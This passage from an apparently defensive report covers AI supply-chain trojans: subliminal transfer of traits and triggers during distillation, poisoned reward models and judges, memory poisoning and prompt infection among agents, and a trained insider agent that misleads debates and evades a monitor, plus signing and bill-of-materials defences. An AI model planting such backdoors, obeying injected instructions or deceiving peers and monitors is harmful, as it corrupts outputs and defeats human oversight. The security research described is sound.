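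The researchers tested six published defences on models attacked for CIFAR-10:

- Neural Cleanse and a similar detector, ABS, passed all six trojaned models.
- MNTD caught the two models based on one large network and mostly missed the other four.
- NAD, which tries to remove trojans, left the attack largely intact. On ResNet50 it still succeeded 99% of the time.
- D-BR failed to remove the trojan and reduced accuracy to 13.9%.
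- CLP removed the trojan but reduced accuracy from 77.5% to 52.1%.

Yang and colleagues count CLP as a failure because it lowered accuracy. But a clean version of the same network reached only 54.1% on this task, so CLP left the user with roughly the accuracy they would have had from an honest supplier.

Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* says the scans come back clean because the trojan is still dormant when users run them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers ran the three detectors on models that already had the learned border.

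BadBone works only if the user chooses prompt learning and follows the attacker's list of categories. The attacker must also know roughly what the task is. When the attacker used a different set of everyday photographs in place of the user's data, the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time. With photographs of faces, it succeeded 79.3% of the time, but the customised model classified only 11.5% of ordinary images correctly, barely better than guessing among ten classes. According to Help Net Security, there is no record of the attack in deployed systems.

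### Training data written by another model

Developers often train one language model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. This is called distillation. A careful developer might read or filter the teacher's output first, but in 2025 Cloud and others reported that a student can pick up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. The procedure, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, has four steps:

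1. The researchers instruct a teacher to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discard any answer containing anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers that it loves cats. Reading the lists would not have warned the developer, since they contain only numbers.

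Cloud and others explained the effect by the student and teacher starting from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let *θ* be the weights of the student before training and *θ* + *d* the weights of the teacher, where *d* is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one step of size *η* changes the student's weights by

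*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*J* *d*.

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is *d* · *s* = *η*|*Jd*|², which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher therefore either moves the student partly in the teacher's direction or does not move it in that direction at all. A student that starts from different weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee does not hold. The argument covers only small changes and single steps, and it does not establish how much of a trait the student will acquire.

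Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether training on numbers could also pass on a trojan, which, unlike a love of cats, has a trigger. They trained teachers to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Students from the same base model then learned from 90,000 lists of numbers, which contained no names or French. On average, the students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and for none of the other prompts. The students therefore learned the correct trigger but responded to it much less often.

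The experiment favoured the trojan in two ways. The researchers kept only the most characteristic half of the teacher's answers, and they gave the student the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain far more information than the numbers alone. A student that learned from the numbers alone needed 4.5 million lists, and its success rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training.

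In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher model cheat at a computer chess game. Students trained on numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. This matters for anyone who distils agents, because the students inherited a series of actions and not just a favourite word.

#### Does the student need the same base model?

Transfer through lists of numbers nearly requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Cloud and others found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction, for three animals. Dubiński and colleagues improved a Qwen student's letter counting with unrelated text from a Qwen teacher, but the same method did not help a student based on Nvidia's Nemotron.

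The main exception comes from *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). Tang, Anand and Paulo ran thousands of trials with small open models and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows the share of students that preferred the chosen animal more strongly than any control, and how much their preference typically rose.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
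|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually weak, and it looks stronger than it is in the last column, which leaves out the students that did not beat the controls. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between same-model and cross-model students in larger models. After training on a million lists from a Qwen teacher, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers and a Qwen student in 57% to 80%. Each setting was run only once.

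The requirement is much looser for other kinds of data. Draganov and others found in 2026 that ordinary prose can pass a preference from one model family to another, even after filtering. Tang and colleagues tested a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, partly because the teacher gave higher probabilities to animal names, even though no animals appeared in the text. In one pairing of different models, almost none of the preference passed once the researchers left those names out of the training. If a developer filters the text but trains on the full probabilities, the student can still learn the preference from those probabilities.

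#### How robust is the effect?

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. In their experiments, it appeared only when they trained the student through an adapter, not when they trained all its weights. Tang and colleagues dispute this because they found transfer in a 160-million-parameter model after training all its weights. Full training therefore does not reliably prevent subliminal learning.

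The effect also depended on the system prompt. One of Nief and colleagues' students chose wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in its training and in 12.9% with no system prompt. The preference is therefore unreliable for an attacker, but a tester who used a different prompt could also miss it.

Researchers disagree about whether scrambling the data helps. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the signal does not depend on meaning, so shuffling or paraphrasing the data destroys it. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

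### Scores from a reward model or judge

A model can also mislead another by grading it. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. The language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. It receives only a number and has no independent standard for checking it. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a high score, training makes that answer more likely.

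Rando and Tramèr studied this route in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). Their attacker, one of the people comparing answers, adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The reward model learns to prefer harmful answers when the trigger is present, and the language model learns to give them. The trigger then works on requests that were not in the training data.

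In models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the comparisons for the trojan to survive both stages. That is 5,000 in a set of 100,000, which is a lot for one dishonest worker but feasible for a contractor that supplies much of the data. A smaller share corrupted the reward model, so the second stage offered some protection. Souly and colleagues' finding that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough may not apply here, because they studied models that learn directly from poisoned text.

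Developers also use language models as judges, to compare products, choose training examples or block harmful text. Tong and others trojaned such judges in *BadJudge* (2025). The attacker controls the judge and one of the models it grades, and puts the trigger in that model's answers. Poisoning 1% of the judge's training data tripled the scores of those answers. When the attacker could alter the judge's weights, the average score rose from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5.

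A judge model with a trojan still grades ordinary answers fairly, so the usual tests would miss the trojan. If a company uses the judge to pick a supplier, a false grade may lead it to buy a bad model. If the grades decide what goes into a training set, false grades influence the new model's weights, and replacing the judge afterwards will not undo that.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" a trojan that survives replacement of the compiler it is hidden in. A compiler is a program that translates human-readable source code into machine instructions. It has source code too, and programmers usually build each new version with the previous one.

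Thompson's trojan has two parts. The first adds a secret password to the Unix login program when the compiler translates it. The second inserts both parts into any compiler that the compromised one translates. The attacker needs to build this compiler only once and can then delete the trojan from the source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but the compiler they build from it will contain the trojan, and so will the next compiler built with that one.

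The comparison with models holds best for the limits of inspection. Thompson's clean source code resembles the lists of numbers in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, which contained neither the trigger nor the payload. In both cases, the inspector also needs to know about the tool that translated the code or wrote the numbers. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves. This is hardly practical advice for AI developers, since Reese and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can fully vet the outside data and pre-trained models it depends on.

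The evidence is much weaker for a trojan that persists from one generation of models to the next. Thompson's compiler copies its trojan exactly every time, whereas the student models tested by Dubiński and colleagues kept about a quarter of their teachers' response. If every later generation also kept a quarter, the rate would fall from 95.5% to 23.5%, then to about 6% and 1.4%. This is only an illustration, because the researchers tested a single generation. Starting again from a new base model would probably weaken the trojan further, at least if the old model contributes only unrelated data.

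Thompson's compiler also detects when it is compiling its successor and modifies it. The number experiments involved no such mechanism, and the French-speaking trojan was passed on as a side effect of imitation. A closer parallel would be a trojan that poisoned training data or falsified grades whenever the model helped to build its successor. The experiments described here tested parts of that process separately, but none tested the whole cycle. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much subliminal transfer matters in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied and may be related in meaning to the trait.

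Models also lack a check that works for compilers. David A. Wheeler showed that a programmer can build the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to build the same source again, and compare the final program with the suspect one bit by bit. If the compiler always produces the same output from the same source, an unexplained difference is evidence of tampering. Two training runs normally produce different weights even without tampering, so a difference between models would not be such evidence.

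## How one compromised agent acts on other agents

Agents that work as a group exchange messages in both directions, so a compromised agent can watch how the others respond, answer their objections and try again. It can do this as an ordinary member of the group, without access to the other agents' weights or instructions. In a distillation experiment, by contrast, the student model copies the teacher, but the teacher receives no information about the student.

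### Four channels

The simplest way for a compromised agent to affect other agents is to pass them bad work. In a team of coding agents, one may analyse the request, a second write the program and a third test it. If the second agent is compromised, its sabotage succeeds when the tester misses the bugs. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found that a false comment can easily get a bug past a reviewing agent. On a short programming problem, the agent noticed a bug when the code had no comments, but approved the code when a comment claimed that the same bug had been corrected. Such comments could mislead all six multi-agent systems they studied.

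A compromised agent can do harm by making a false argument, even if no other agent uses its work. Many systems have agents debate a question and revise their answers after reading one another's reasons, because this tends to correct individual mistakes. But when agents revise their answers this way, a compromised agent in the debate can also persuade them to adopt a false one.

A message can also carry an order instead of an argument, which makes it a prompt injection from another agent. In Prompt Infection, which Lee and Tiwari described in 2024, the injected instructions replicate because each recipient passes them on to the next agent. The attack works only if agents obey text they should treat as information and other agents read their output. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured something close to the first step in *TAMAS*, a set of tests for groups of four agents. They planted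 instructions in material that agents received from tools and other outside sources, and in one type of group the agents carried them out in 56% of runs. In another run, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as possibly malicious but then deleted them anyway.

A compromised agent can influence others through shared memory long after it has finished its own task. Many agents save records of past tasks and look up similar ones before starting a new task. In AgentPoison (Chen and others, 2024), the attacker plants a few harmful records and designs a trigger that causes the agent to retrieve them when it appears in a request. MINJA (Dong and others, 2025) does not require direct access to the memory, because the attacker talks to the agent like any other user and the agent saves the harmful records itself. Both attacks work only if the attacker can influence the memory and an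 agent later retrieves the record and trusts it. The harmful record resembles a trojan because it has no effect until the right request arrives, but it is stored in the memory rather than the weights. It therefore remains until it is deleted, even if the agent that wrote it is replaced.

### An insider trained to persuade

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines the second channel, false argument. Each debate had three honest agents and one insider. The agents received a multiple-choice question from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects, and each gave an answer with a short argument. Over three rounds, they read one another's latest arguments and could change their answers. The honest agents then submitted final answers, and the majority decided the outcome. The insider had no vote, so it could succeed only by changing the others' answers.

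The honest agents all ran on Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. Their instructions made one of them extremely suggestible and told the other two, the neutral agents, to weigh their own reasoning against the others' arguments. The insider ran on a model less than half that size. It received a randomly chosen wrong answer to argue for, and its instructions told it that the answer was wrong.

An insider would need a great many debates to learn by trial and error against the real agents, so Ju and colleagues first built a simulator of the honest agents. They fine-tuned a small language model on the records of 11,528 debates to reproduce what an honest agent wrote and answered after reading a given set of messages. From the second round on, the simulator's answer matched the recorded one 82.7% of the time. The real agents vary from run to run, and when they were rerun on the same messages, their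 answers matched the recorded ones 84.7% of the time, so the simulator was close to the best possible accuracy. A version trained on only 3,000 debates was almost as accurate.

The insider also needed a score to maximise. Let *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ be the probabilities that the three honest agents will choose the insider's wrong answer. The score is their average:

Φ = (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃) / 3.

Training then had three stages:

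1. The insider wrote several arguments for the same point in a debate, and the simulator predicted Φ for each. The researchers trained the insider to prefer arguments with a high Φ to those with a low one.
2. The insider practised whole debates against the simulator. Its reward after each round was the change in Φ. At the end it gained 1 if the majority chose its wrong answer and lost 1 if the majority chose the correct one. Smaller penalties discouraged clumsy or overlong text.
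3. The insider took part in about 2,900 debates with the real agents, and the researchers repeated the first stage with arguments it wrote there.

In the finished attack, the insider drafted eight arguments each round and sent the one with the highest predicted Φ. The table shows how often the honest agents' final answers were correct on 400 new questions, each debated three times.

| Insider | Honest agents' accuracy (%) |
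|---|---|
| None | 68.9 |
| Untrained model with instructions to mislead | 61.0 |
| After stage 1 | 57.1 |
| After stage 2 | 45.4 |
| After stage 3 | 31.9 |
| After stage 3, choosing among eight arguments | 25.4 |

Hostile instructions alone reduced the honest agents' accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and training and selection reduced it by another 36. An experiment that only tells an agent to misbehave may therefore greatly underestimate what a trained insider could do. The best earlier attack the researchers tried, a persuader trained on about 52,000 live conversations, reduced accuracy to 42.8%.

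The suggestible agent made the insider's task easier, because the insider then had to persuade only one more agent to get a majority, but this does not explain the whole result. Even if the suggestible agent had been wrong every time, an overall accuracy of 25.4% means that the two neutral agents were right in at most 38% of their answers.

The insider's arguments were fairly crude. One question asked for the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in Python. The insider wrote out the addition, gave the total as 12 and announced a consensus on that answer. A neutral agent that had answered 10 agreed with the calculation and switched to 12. According to the researchers, the insider had learned to present false derivations, assert its answer with confidence and claim that the group had already agreed.

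Its skill carried over to four question sets it had not been trained on, where accuracy fell by 38 to 53 points, including from 84.0% to 33.7% on medical licensing questions. Rewording the honest agents' instructions reduced the effect only slightly. But all the honest agents in these debates ran on the same fairly small model, so the figures do not show how easily a larger model, or a mixture of models, would be misled.

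#### Could a monitor identify it?

Ju and colleagues gave the finished transcripts to a monitor, another copy of Qwen3.5-9B, which had to name the insider or answer that all four agents were honest. They did not give it the correct answer to the question. The monitor identified the insider in 13.0% of debates, compared with 58.7% for the best earlier attack. In 68.5% of debates, the insider both won the majority over to its wrong answer and escaped identification.

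The monitor also accused an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no insider. If 100 out of 1,000 debates contained an insider, the monitor would identify about 13 of the insiders and accuse an honest agent in about 185 of the other 900 debates. An operator who removed every accused agent would mostly remove honest ones. The researchers did not test a more capable monitor, or one that could check the arithmetic with a calculator, and either might do much better.

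### Filtering messages and training the listeners

The researchers then tried four defences. Three filter what each honest agent reads, using ideas from research on Byzantine agreement, the problem of how a group can agree when some members lie. The fourth, adversarial training, changes the honest agents themselves.

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy without insider (%) | Accuracy with insider (%) |
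|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each agent reads every reply | 68.9 | 25.4 |
| W-MSR | Each agent ignores the dissenting reply with the least support | 68.4 | 46.1 |
| SAC | A language model scores the replies, and each agent ignores at most one that scores below its own | 68.3 | 36.8 |
| CP-WBFT | Each agent ignores replies produced with less confidence than its own | 67.9 | 32.3 |
| Adversarial training | Honest agents learn from recorded attacks not to change their answers | 71.3 | 68.8 |

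The filters have weaknesses. W-MSR works best while only the insider gives the wrong answer. Once the suggestible agent has adopted that answer, it has as much support as some honest ones, and the filter may remove an honest reply instead. SAC relies on a language model to judge the arguments, and the insider was trained to sound convincing to one. CP-WBFT calculates confidence from the probability that a model gave to its own answer, so an agent cannot raise it just by claiming to be sure, but an honest reply can have low confidence.

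For adversarial training, the researchers first recorded how each honest agent answered in debates on the same questions without the insider. They then put the agent into the debate with the insider, sampled several replies and trained it to prefer those that matched the answer it gave without the insider. The training used 5,652 pairs of replies and did not include the correct answers, so the agents learned to resist being talked out of an answer whether or not it was right. It did not reduce their accuracy in debates without an insider, and it protected them against the best earlier attack, under which their accuracy was 68.1%.

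The recorded attacks came from an earlier version of the same insider, and the researchers never retrained the insider against any of the defences. A real attacker might well do so once the old arguments stopped working. The 68.8% figure is therefore good evidence of how the defence performs against an attacker that does not adapt, but much weaker evidence of how it performs against one that does. The experiment also had only one insider, so no other compromised agent could support its arguments. Finally, whoever uses the defence must be able to fine-tune the honest agents, which a company that rents a model may not be able to do.

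### Where the insider sits

A few months earlier, some of the same researchers studied a simpler task in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each agent starts at a random whole number from 0 to 20, then announces a new number and sends a short message in every round. The honest agents succeed if they all reach the same number within ten rounds, and the insider tries to prevent this. Because no number is the correct answer, the game measures whether the insider can disrupt agreement, not whether it can talk the other agents out of a correct answer.

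Three honest agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o reached agreement in 95% of games with a fourth honest agent, in 86% with an insider that had hostile instructions, and in 83% with a trained insider. Sun and colleagues call these results preliminary. They tested ten mixtures of stubborn, suggestible and neutral agents, with 50 games for each. In five of them, the trained insider did less damage than the untrained one. The three-point gap between the insiders could be due to chance.

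The trained insider in that study chose only a number, which the software inserted into a standard sentence. When Ju and colleagues repeated the game with Qwen agents and an insider that learned to write its own messages, agreement fell from 45.8% to 14.0%. An insider trained to choose only the number, with another model writing the accompanying message, reduced agreement to 23.2%, so the insider's messages mattered as well as the number it chose. Even in a longer version with 50 rounds and four to eight honest agents, at least 62% of games with the insider ended without agreement, compared with 35% to 48% without it.

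In this game, the CP-WBFT filter raised agreement from 45.8% to 71.5% when there was no attack. With the trained insider present, agreement was 13.8%, about the same as with no filter. A developer who tested the filter only on honest groups would have missed this failure.

Ju and colleagues also varied who could communicate with whom. Each arrangement had five honest agents and a sixth that was either the insider or another honest agent. The table shows how often the first five reached agreement within 20 rounds.

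| Arrangement | Agents linked to the insider | Agreement without insider (%) | Agreement with insider (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 5 | 38.4 | 17.7 |
| Star, insider at the centre | 5 | 24.1 | 1.8 |
| Ring | 2 | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| Line, insider in the middle | 2 | 12.9 | 2.5 |
| Line, insider at one end | 1 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Star, insider at the edge | 1 | 80.4 | 88.1 |

An insider linked to only one agent did no measurable harm in either the line or the star, but neither case is a strong test. The agents in the line hardly ever agreed anyway, so the insider had almost nothing to disrupt. In the star, the central agent was honest and had been told to be stubborn. The others could see only that agent, which barely moved, so they gathered around it. A suggestible central agent might have passed the insider's influence on to everyone.

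The researchers describe the harm as smaller in the ring than in the fully linked group, because agreement fell by 9 points instead of 21. But the harm was proportionally larger in the ring, where the insider prevented about five in six of the agreements that would otherwise have been reached. Two links can therefore be enough for an insider to disrupt a group that already communicates poorly. The insider did the most harm at the centre of the star, where every message between honest agents had to pass through it.

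### Chains, committees and supervisors

The number game is very different from the work that companies give agents. Huang and colleagues tested more practical tasks: writing code, solving arithmetic problems, translating, and judging which of two answers is better. They compared six systems, each with one of three structures. In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. In a flat group, agents talk to one another as equals. In a hierarchy, several agents work on the same problem and a higher-ranking agent compares their results.

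One study made one agent faulty in each system, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting mistakes into its messages. On a scale of 0 to 100, performance fell by 23.7 points in chains, 10.5 in flat groups and 5.5 in hierarchies. This ranking makes sense because a supervisor with several versions of an answer can reject the bad one, while the next agent in a chain has only one version. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, and doesn't explain the difference, but hierarchies still have the smallest losses.

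Only two systems represented each structure. One of the chains and one of the flat groups only wrote code, the task on which a faulty agent did the most damage (22.6 points, compared with 4.7 for translation). Part of the apparent advantage of hierarchies may therefore come from the mix of tasks. More importantly, the faulty agent in a hierarchy was always a worker, never the supervisor. When the researchers moved the fault to an agent that gives instructions, results got worse. In MetaGPT, a chain, 26.8% of programs worked with a faulty coder and 22.0% with a faulty product manager. In Camel, a flat group, the figures were 29.3% when the agent that follows instructions was faulty and 25.3% when the agent that gives them was.

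The kind of error also mattered. The agents usually caught syntax errors but often missed code that ran and did the wrong thing. Some systems even did better with obvious errors inserted, because another agent asked for a correction and the rewrite also fixed an existing mistake. A saboteur therefore does more harm with plausible errors than with obvious ones.

Two additions restored most of the performance that a three-agent coding chain lost to a compromised agent. The researchers told every agent to challenge what it received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. The chain solved 76.2% of problems with no compromised agent, 43.3% after the researchers rewrote one agent's instructions, and 75.0% with that agent and both additions. This was a far better result than SAC achieved in the debates, although SAC also relies on language models to spot bad messages.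 One likely reason is that nobody had trained the faulty coder to get its errors past a reader. Code is also easier to check than an argument about a hard exam question. A compromised inspector would have even more power than a compromised coder, because it sees and can alter every message.

Kavathekar and colleagues provide a partial check on the ranking. They tested groups of agents on tasks in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. They counted an attack as successful if the group took the harmful action or, in some tests, failed to finish its job. The table averages their results over ten language models.

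| Attack | Success with a central coordinator (%) | Success with a fixed order of turns (%) | Success when agents choose who goes next (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disruptive agent | 43.6 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Two agents that contradict each other | 9.8 | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Agents that collude | 4.2 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Instructions hidden in outside material | 27.4 | 56.4 | 51.8 |

The three designs did about equally badly against a single disruptive agent. Each average covers 500 runs, so a gap of four points could be chance. The coordinator made a clearer difference with contradictions and hidden instructions. Collusion looks surprisingly weak partly because the scoring often counted an attack as failed when only one of the agents had carried out its share. In a second software framework, CrewAI, the coordinated and sequential designs had similar average safety scores, 37.1% and 36.0%.

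The studies' findings are more consistent about the agent at the centre of a group than about hierarchies in general. An honest central agent that compares the others' work can limit the damage from a bad one, as in Huang and colleagues' hierarchies and the star with a stubborn centre. A bad agent at the centre does more harm than it could elsewhere, and Kavathekar and colleagues warn that a coordinator is a single point of failure. The supervisor therefore needs more careful vetting than the workers. It is still unclear how much a supervisor helps, because the studies measured different things (quality of work, harmful actions and agreement) and only Huang and colleagues found a large advantage against a single bad agent.

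### Hostile instructions and hostile weights

None of these four studies used a trojan in the sense of behaviour that waits for a trigger. Kavathekar and colleagues changed the compromised agents' system prompts, and Huang and colleagues rewrote instructions or altered messages. Their compromised agents ran on ordinary models, and an operator who read the prompts could have found and deleted the problem. Sun and colleagues used hostile instructions in one version and a trained program that picked numbers in the other.

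Ju and colleagues' insider comes closest to a trojaned component, because its skill at misleading others is in its weights. But anyone who read its system prompt would have found the hostile instructions. It also argued for a wrong answer in every debate, so a group could have rejected it after a few trial debates with known answers. A trojaned agent would pass that trial because it would argue honestly until the trigger appeared.

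The experiments are therefore evidence about what happens after a trojan activates, but only if its payload is comparable. The payload in Zeng and colleagues' attack would not be, because the edited neurons produced a fixed string of about seven tokens, which can run a command but cannot sustain an argument for three rounds. A trojaned model would need similar training plus a trigger to argue as well as Ju and colleagues' insider. Fine-tuning could provide both, but none of the four studies combined them.

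They also made only one or a few agents hostile at a time. If every agent in a group runs on the same trojaned base model, a trigger phrase in one message could activate the trojan in every agent that reads it. A debate would then lose the honest majority it depends on within one round.

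## Listing the components and checking where they came from

Agents with different names and suppliers may all run on one base model without their operator knowing it. A written list of components exposes shared parts like this. The list should include datasets, adapters, code libraries and tools as well as models, and for each one it should record:

- who can change it, including suppliers and staff with write access;
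- what it reads, because triggers and injected instructions usually arrive that way;
- what relies on it, which shows where its errors would go next;
- what it can do, which limits the harm it could cause directly.

Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers customers' emails. An open-weight base model, modified by an adapter, drafts each reply using an index of the company's help pages. A second copy of the base model, without the adapter, acts as a grader and scores the draft. An email tool sends the draft if its score is high enough. Every month, the company trains a new adapter on the replies with the best scores.

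| Component | Who can change it | What it reads | What relies on it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its publisher; staff with access to the model store | Customers' emails, help pages, drafts | Adapter, grader, email tool | Write replies, grade them, call the email tool |
| Adapter | The contractor who trains it; the same staff | Customers' emails, help pages | Email tool, next adapter | Change any reply |
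| Document index | 60 employees who edit help pages | Help pages | Base model and adapter | Supply text for replies |
| Email tool | Its vendor; the company's engineers | Approved replies, customers' addresses | Customers | Send email to anyone |
| Grader | Anyone who can change the base model; staff who write its instructions | Customers' emails, drafts | Email tool, next adapter | Release a reply, choose training examples |

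An analyst can find out how far a compromise of one component would reach by marking everything that relies on it, then everything that relies on those parts, and so on until there is nothing new to mark.

A false help page can put false information into the drafts, which can then reach customers and the next adapter, but the grader is still sound and may reject a bad reply. A compromised grader can release bad replies and pick bad training examples, but it can't write either. The email tool could leak or misdirect a lot of mail, though no other component learns from it.

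The base model affects more of the system than any other component because it both writes the replies and grades them. An attacker with a trojan prepared for both jobs could put the trigger in a customer's email. The assistant would write the harmful reply, and the grader, which reads the same email, would approve it. The reply could then enter the training data for the next adapter. Running the grader on an unrelated base model would prevent one trojan from controlling both the reply and its grade, but it would add another model to check.

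A component's reach is different from its likelihood of being compromised. Sixty people can edit the help pages and far fewer can alter the base model, so the index may well cause more incidents than the model, even though each one does less damage.

### Hashes and signatures

The simplest way to check a file is to compare its hash with the published one. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash under a modern method such as SHA-256. A match therefore shows that the file is identical to the one used to calculate the published hash. But an intruder who can replace a model on a download page can often replace the hash there too.

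A digital signature deals with this problem. The publisher creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a standard method for models in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The method works as follows:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file that belongs to the model, including its configuration and its tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens).
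2. It puts the hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the whole manifest with the publisher's private key.
4. The user's software calculates the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the public key.

If an attacker changes a model's weights, they no longer match the manifest, and rewriting the manifest to match invalidates its signature. The attacker could sign the new manifest with another key, but the signature would then carry the wrong identity, so users have to know whose signature to expect. They supply that identity when they check a model with the signing tool described in *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore. NVIDIA marks the signed models in its catalogue, and users can verify them with the same tool.

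A valid signature shows that a model is unchanged since its publisher signed it, not that it was clean at the time. If Paxton-Fear had signed the model she trained to write vulnerable code, it would have passed the check. So would a model that a human insider had altered before its developer signed it. Signing a model immediately after training leaves less time for such tampering. The signature on a base model also does not cover an adapter that somebody else has made for it.

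Some model file formats can run code when a file is opened. Safetensors, a common alternative, stores only arrays of numbers and descriptions of them, so opening the file runs no code. It does not protect against a trojan in the numbers, or against a malicious script in the same folder that users run when following the instructions.

Datasets need hashes too. Reese and colleagues describe a talk in which the security researcher Will Pearce pointed out that some large training sets are spread over many web domains, some of which expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain and change the files on it, and developers who still trust that address will download the new versions. Developers could detect the change by comparing the files with hashes recorded when the dataset was first assembled, but this would not reveal poison that was already there.

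### Bills of materials and training records

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the parts in a program. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a version for AI systems, agreed by the cybersecurity agencies of all seven countries. It groups the entries into seven clusters: the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The entries most useful for tracing a trojan are:

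- a hash for each model and dataset;
- each model's lineage, meaning the models from which developers fine-tuned or distilled it;
- the origin of each dataset, how its makers collected and labelled it and, for synthetic data, how they generated it;
- the flow of data between components, including messages between agents;
- a link to a list of the hardware, if one exists.

The lineage entry shows whether a student and its teacher share a base model. If they do, filtering the teacher's output may not be enough to keep the student from picking up the teacher's traits, an effect called subliminal learning.

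This list would fill in much of the inventory above, but it names the producers of models and datasets, not everyone with write access. The working group considered including an entry for how much a system can decide on its own, which would help people judge the impact of a compromise, but decided against it. Companies therefore have to add the column on what each component can do.

The G7 document is voluntary, and it warns that a bill of materials is not enough alone and needs to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. Shortly afterwards, in July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from many countries issued general guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) notes that these elements apply to all software and that AI systems may need more. Tools for AI bills of materials are less mature.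 According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), groups within OWASP, a software security community, are still exploring open-source ones.

The main benefit of listing components comes after somebody finds a problem. If a dataset is found to contain poisoned examples, a company with good records can look up every model trained on it and every product that uses one of those models. In its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI likewise expects such lists to speed up the response to security breaches.

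A list can be wrong. Sharif, in a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, objects that the two common formats for these lists record a model's lineage without any cryptographic proof of it. The G7 version partly addresses this objection by including the author's signature and a hash that ties each entry to a particular file. But a supplier can sign a false statement. An honest supplier may also not have the information, in which case the G7 guidance is to write "unknown". Buyers who rent a model over the internet will often see that entry, since they never receive a file to hash.

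Signed training records are meant to link a model's finished weights to the data that trained it. Google (2023) proposed adapting SLSA, a specification for describing how software was built, to machine learning. Such a record would identify the data and code used in a training run and give the hash of the resulting weights. Sharif's proposal extends the records to the model's individual answers. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add training-data sources and hardware to their signatures. A talk listed by SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, describes putting datasets in the same manifest as the model, so that a user could look up which data trained it.

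The value of a training record depends on who writes it, because a dishonest trainer can leave out the poisoned examples. A record produced automatically by a training service that the trainer can't alter is much better evidence, although it shows only which data was used, not whether that data was safe. Repeating the training run to check the record is impractical because runs differ even when the trainer is honest.

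### Comparing a checkpoint with its declared base

If a supplier's bill of materials lists a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) as a fine-tuned version of a public base model, an assessor with both files can easily test the claim by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team recommends doing this before deployment and after every update.

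Each step of ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight that the developer has left adjustable. Developers keep these steps small so that the model does not lose what it has already learned. A direct edit like Lazarus, by contrast, has to repurpose a few neurons, which means replacing most of their weights.

For each neuron *i*, let *c*ᵢ be the length of the difference between its weight vector in the checkpoint and in the base. A useful measure is the share of the total squared change that comes from the *k* neurons that changed most:

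*C*ₖ = (sum of the *k* largest *c*ᵢ²) / (sum of all *c*ᵢ²).

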